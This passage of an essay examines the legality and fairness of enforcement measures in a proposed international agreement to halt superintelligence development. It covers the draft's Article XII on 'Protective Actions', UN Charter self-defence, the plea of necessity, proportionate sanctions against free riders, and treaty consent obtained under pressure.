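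If a project still seemed to be approaching superintelligence, the coalition would move from sanctions to cyber attacks, and then to seizing or disabling hardware. A state that left the agreement would have to give a year's notice and help to neutralise its large chip clusters during that year. It would remain exposed to the same measures afterwards if it tried to build a superintelligence.

MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as models for dealing with such states, but they are discouraging ones. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons and built more. The sanctions may have deterred other countries from following it. But if one superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, a penalty imposed after a state has built one is useless. A government that sees sanctions escalate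 to sabotage may also hurry to finish before anyone can stop it, which MIRI lists among the threats to its plan.

### Article XII and the ban on force

Unlike most treaties, the draft agreement explicitly allows members to use force. Under Article XII, if there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is trying to build a superintelligence, or is about to, any member may take "Protective Actions" to prevent it. These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware and facilities. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, members should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

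The article also requires a member that acts to publish what it is targeting, why, and what would make it stop. The member may not use the operation to take territory or resources or to change a government. It must reduce harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves it considerable discretion. Scher and colleagues favor putting all this in writing because a clear threat is a better deterrent, particularly against governments that think a superintelligence would be good for them, and because explicit limits may prevent abuse.

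The draft bases the right to strike on self-defence under article 51 of the UN Charter, and asserts that the scale and speed of the danger may require acting first. This is a weak legal argument. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments think it also covers an attack that is about to happen, but few accept strikes against a danger that might develop years later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn it. A government that builds a superintelligence in the hope of curing cancer may be reckless, but it is not planning to attack anyone.

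The legal plea of necessity fits the facts better. It can excuse a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a foreign oil tanker wrecked just outside its waters, to burn the oil before it reached the coast, and no government protested. But an abandoned wreck is a very different target from a data centre in another country, and necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm such as the ban on aggression.

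Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, including UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Only the sanctions had clear authority from the Security Council. The others are evidence that governments do such things, but not that the law allows them. Iran and Iraq also had specific obligations, Iran as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Iraq under the 1991 ceasefire terms. A state that never joined the AI agreement would have no comparable obligation. Article XII of the agreement refers to activities "in violation of" earlier articles, but an outsider can't violate articles that don't bind it.

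The members also promise one another not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate. Under the consent rule, this promise doesn't bind the state that gets bombed, and under article 103, states' duties under the Charter override those under any other treaty. In practice, the promise would mostly be between the United States and China, not to fight each other over a strike on another country. That could prevent a terrible war, but it would also remove one of third countries' main protections against either of them.

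The Executive Council would review each action only after it was taken. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. These two governments would also set the limits, judge the evidence and carry out most of the strikes, which makes Stilz's objection to great powers legislating for everyone else especially serious here.

Force would be lawful if the Security Council authorised it, which would require the United States and China to win seven more votes and avoid a veto from Britain, France or Russia. The draft treats an appeal to the Council as a first step, but does not make authorisation a condition for using force. Requiring authorisation would bring Article XII much closer to the Charter, but would leave the members without a lawful military option whenever a veto protected the project.

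### What fairness can justify

States need very little justification to withhold benefits from a state that refuses to join, so a complaint of unfairness is enough. Neighbours who clear snow from a shared drive may decline to lend their shovel to the one who never helps. The main limit is that some benefits are owed for other reasons. A coalition that controlled nearly all the world's AI chips could not treat access to medical systems as a favour, because a hospital it refused could not get them elsewhere.

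Fairness can also justify trade restrictions that take away what a free rider gains by refusing. It limits their size too, since the members are entitled only to a submission similar to their own. The country in the tariff example avoids a burden of $2 billion by staying out, so a penalty of about $2 billion would leave it roughly where the members are. Nordhaus's tariff can exceed that limit because it is proportionate to how much a country sells to the club, while a fair penalty would be proportionate to what the country has failed to contribute. For a trading hub with the same $2 billion share and $400 billion of sales to the club, a 3 per cent tariff would cost $12 billion, six times what it owed.

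A sincere dissenter may owe nothing under fair play, but members can still refuse to buy its CFCs or AI services if the trade would undermine their own restraint. They would be protecting what their restraint achieves rather than enforcing an obligation. If an idle state owes only openness about its chips and researchers, refusing to sell it more chips seems a reasonable precaution, because it might resell them. Blocking its exports of coffee or cloth would be disproportionate.

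Broad sanctions are hard to justify by fairness alone. Most of the people who lose their jobs or savings had no part in their government's decision, and the state's failure to do its share seems too small a wrong to justify harming them. Freezing the assets of a company that profits from banned research is easier to defend. The case for broad sanctions is much stronger if the state is endangering other people's lives and the sanctions have a real chance of stopping it.

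Fairness cannot justify force at all. A bus driver may put a fare dodger off the bus, but not shoot him. Only preventing grave harm could justify killing a technician in a data centre, and that justification would hold even if the refusing state had never benefited from anyone's restraint. It doesn't depend on guilt either, since someone may knock down a sleepwalker who is about to drop a lamp in a barn full of people.

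The justification depends on the evidence. Suppose a strike would kill 500 people directly and had a 20 per cent chance of starting a war that killed 50 million. The expected toll is about 10 million. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people, so the strike would save lives on average only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 800. A strike on a project about to create an uncontrollable superintelligence would easily meet that threshold, but a strike on a laboratory that had trained a model slightly above the draft's limit would almost certainly not. If the state had nuclear weapons, a war could kill far more people, and the strike would then have to reduce the risk of extinction by much more to be justified.

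Governments can badly misjudge such evidence. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. Training runs are easier to conceal than missiles, and a model's abilities are harder to predict, so members could miss a real threat or strike when there was none. Mistaken strikes would be more likely if members treated every breach of the computing limit as proof of an attempt to build superintelligence.

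### Consent given under pressure

If a state signs because tariffs or sanctions have worn it down, its consent may seem worthless. The members' effort to get its signature would then have created no real obligation.

The law is less strict, and voids treaties that a state obtained by threatening unlawful force but not those obtained by economic pressure. At the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention in 1969, many developing countries wanted the rule to cover economic and political coercion too. They settled for a separate declaration condemning such coercion.

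When a state joins under pressure, the moral weight of its consent depends heavily on what the members threatened to do. If a shopkeeper refuses further credit until a customer signs a repayment plan, the signature still counts, because he never owed the customer credit. It would count for much less if he had threatened to keep a coat the customer had left for repair. Similarly, a state that joins to get access to a fishery or to supervised chips has usually given real consent. Its consent means less if the members threatened to cut off medicine or to break their trade commitments without a valid exception.

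Consent given under pressure, even when valid, is poor evidence that the terms were fair or that the state accepted the benefits in Simmons's sense, since he requires that people not regard a benefit as forced on them. As the flags of convenience suggest, a government that joined to escape a penalty may also do as little as it can afterwards. The members could cite its legal obligation, but they would still need inspections.

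Article XII creates a special difficulty. A state that signed because it feared an air strike could argue that the agreement was void from the start, since the strike would have violated the Charter. The members could reply that the threat was aimed at the project, not at the refusal to sign, but this is true only if the state could have escaped the threat by stopping the project without signing. The ozone treaty's exemption offers a similar choice. If the AI coalition did the same, a state could shut down its dangerous projects, let inspectors confirm it, and then decide freely whether to accept the rest of the agreement.
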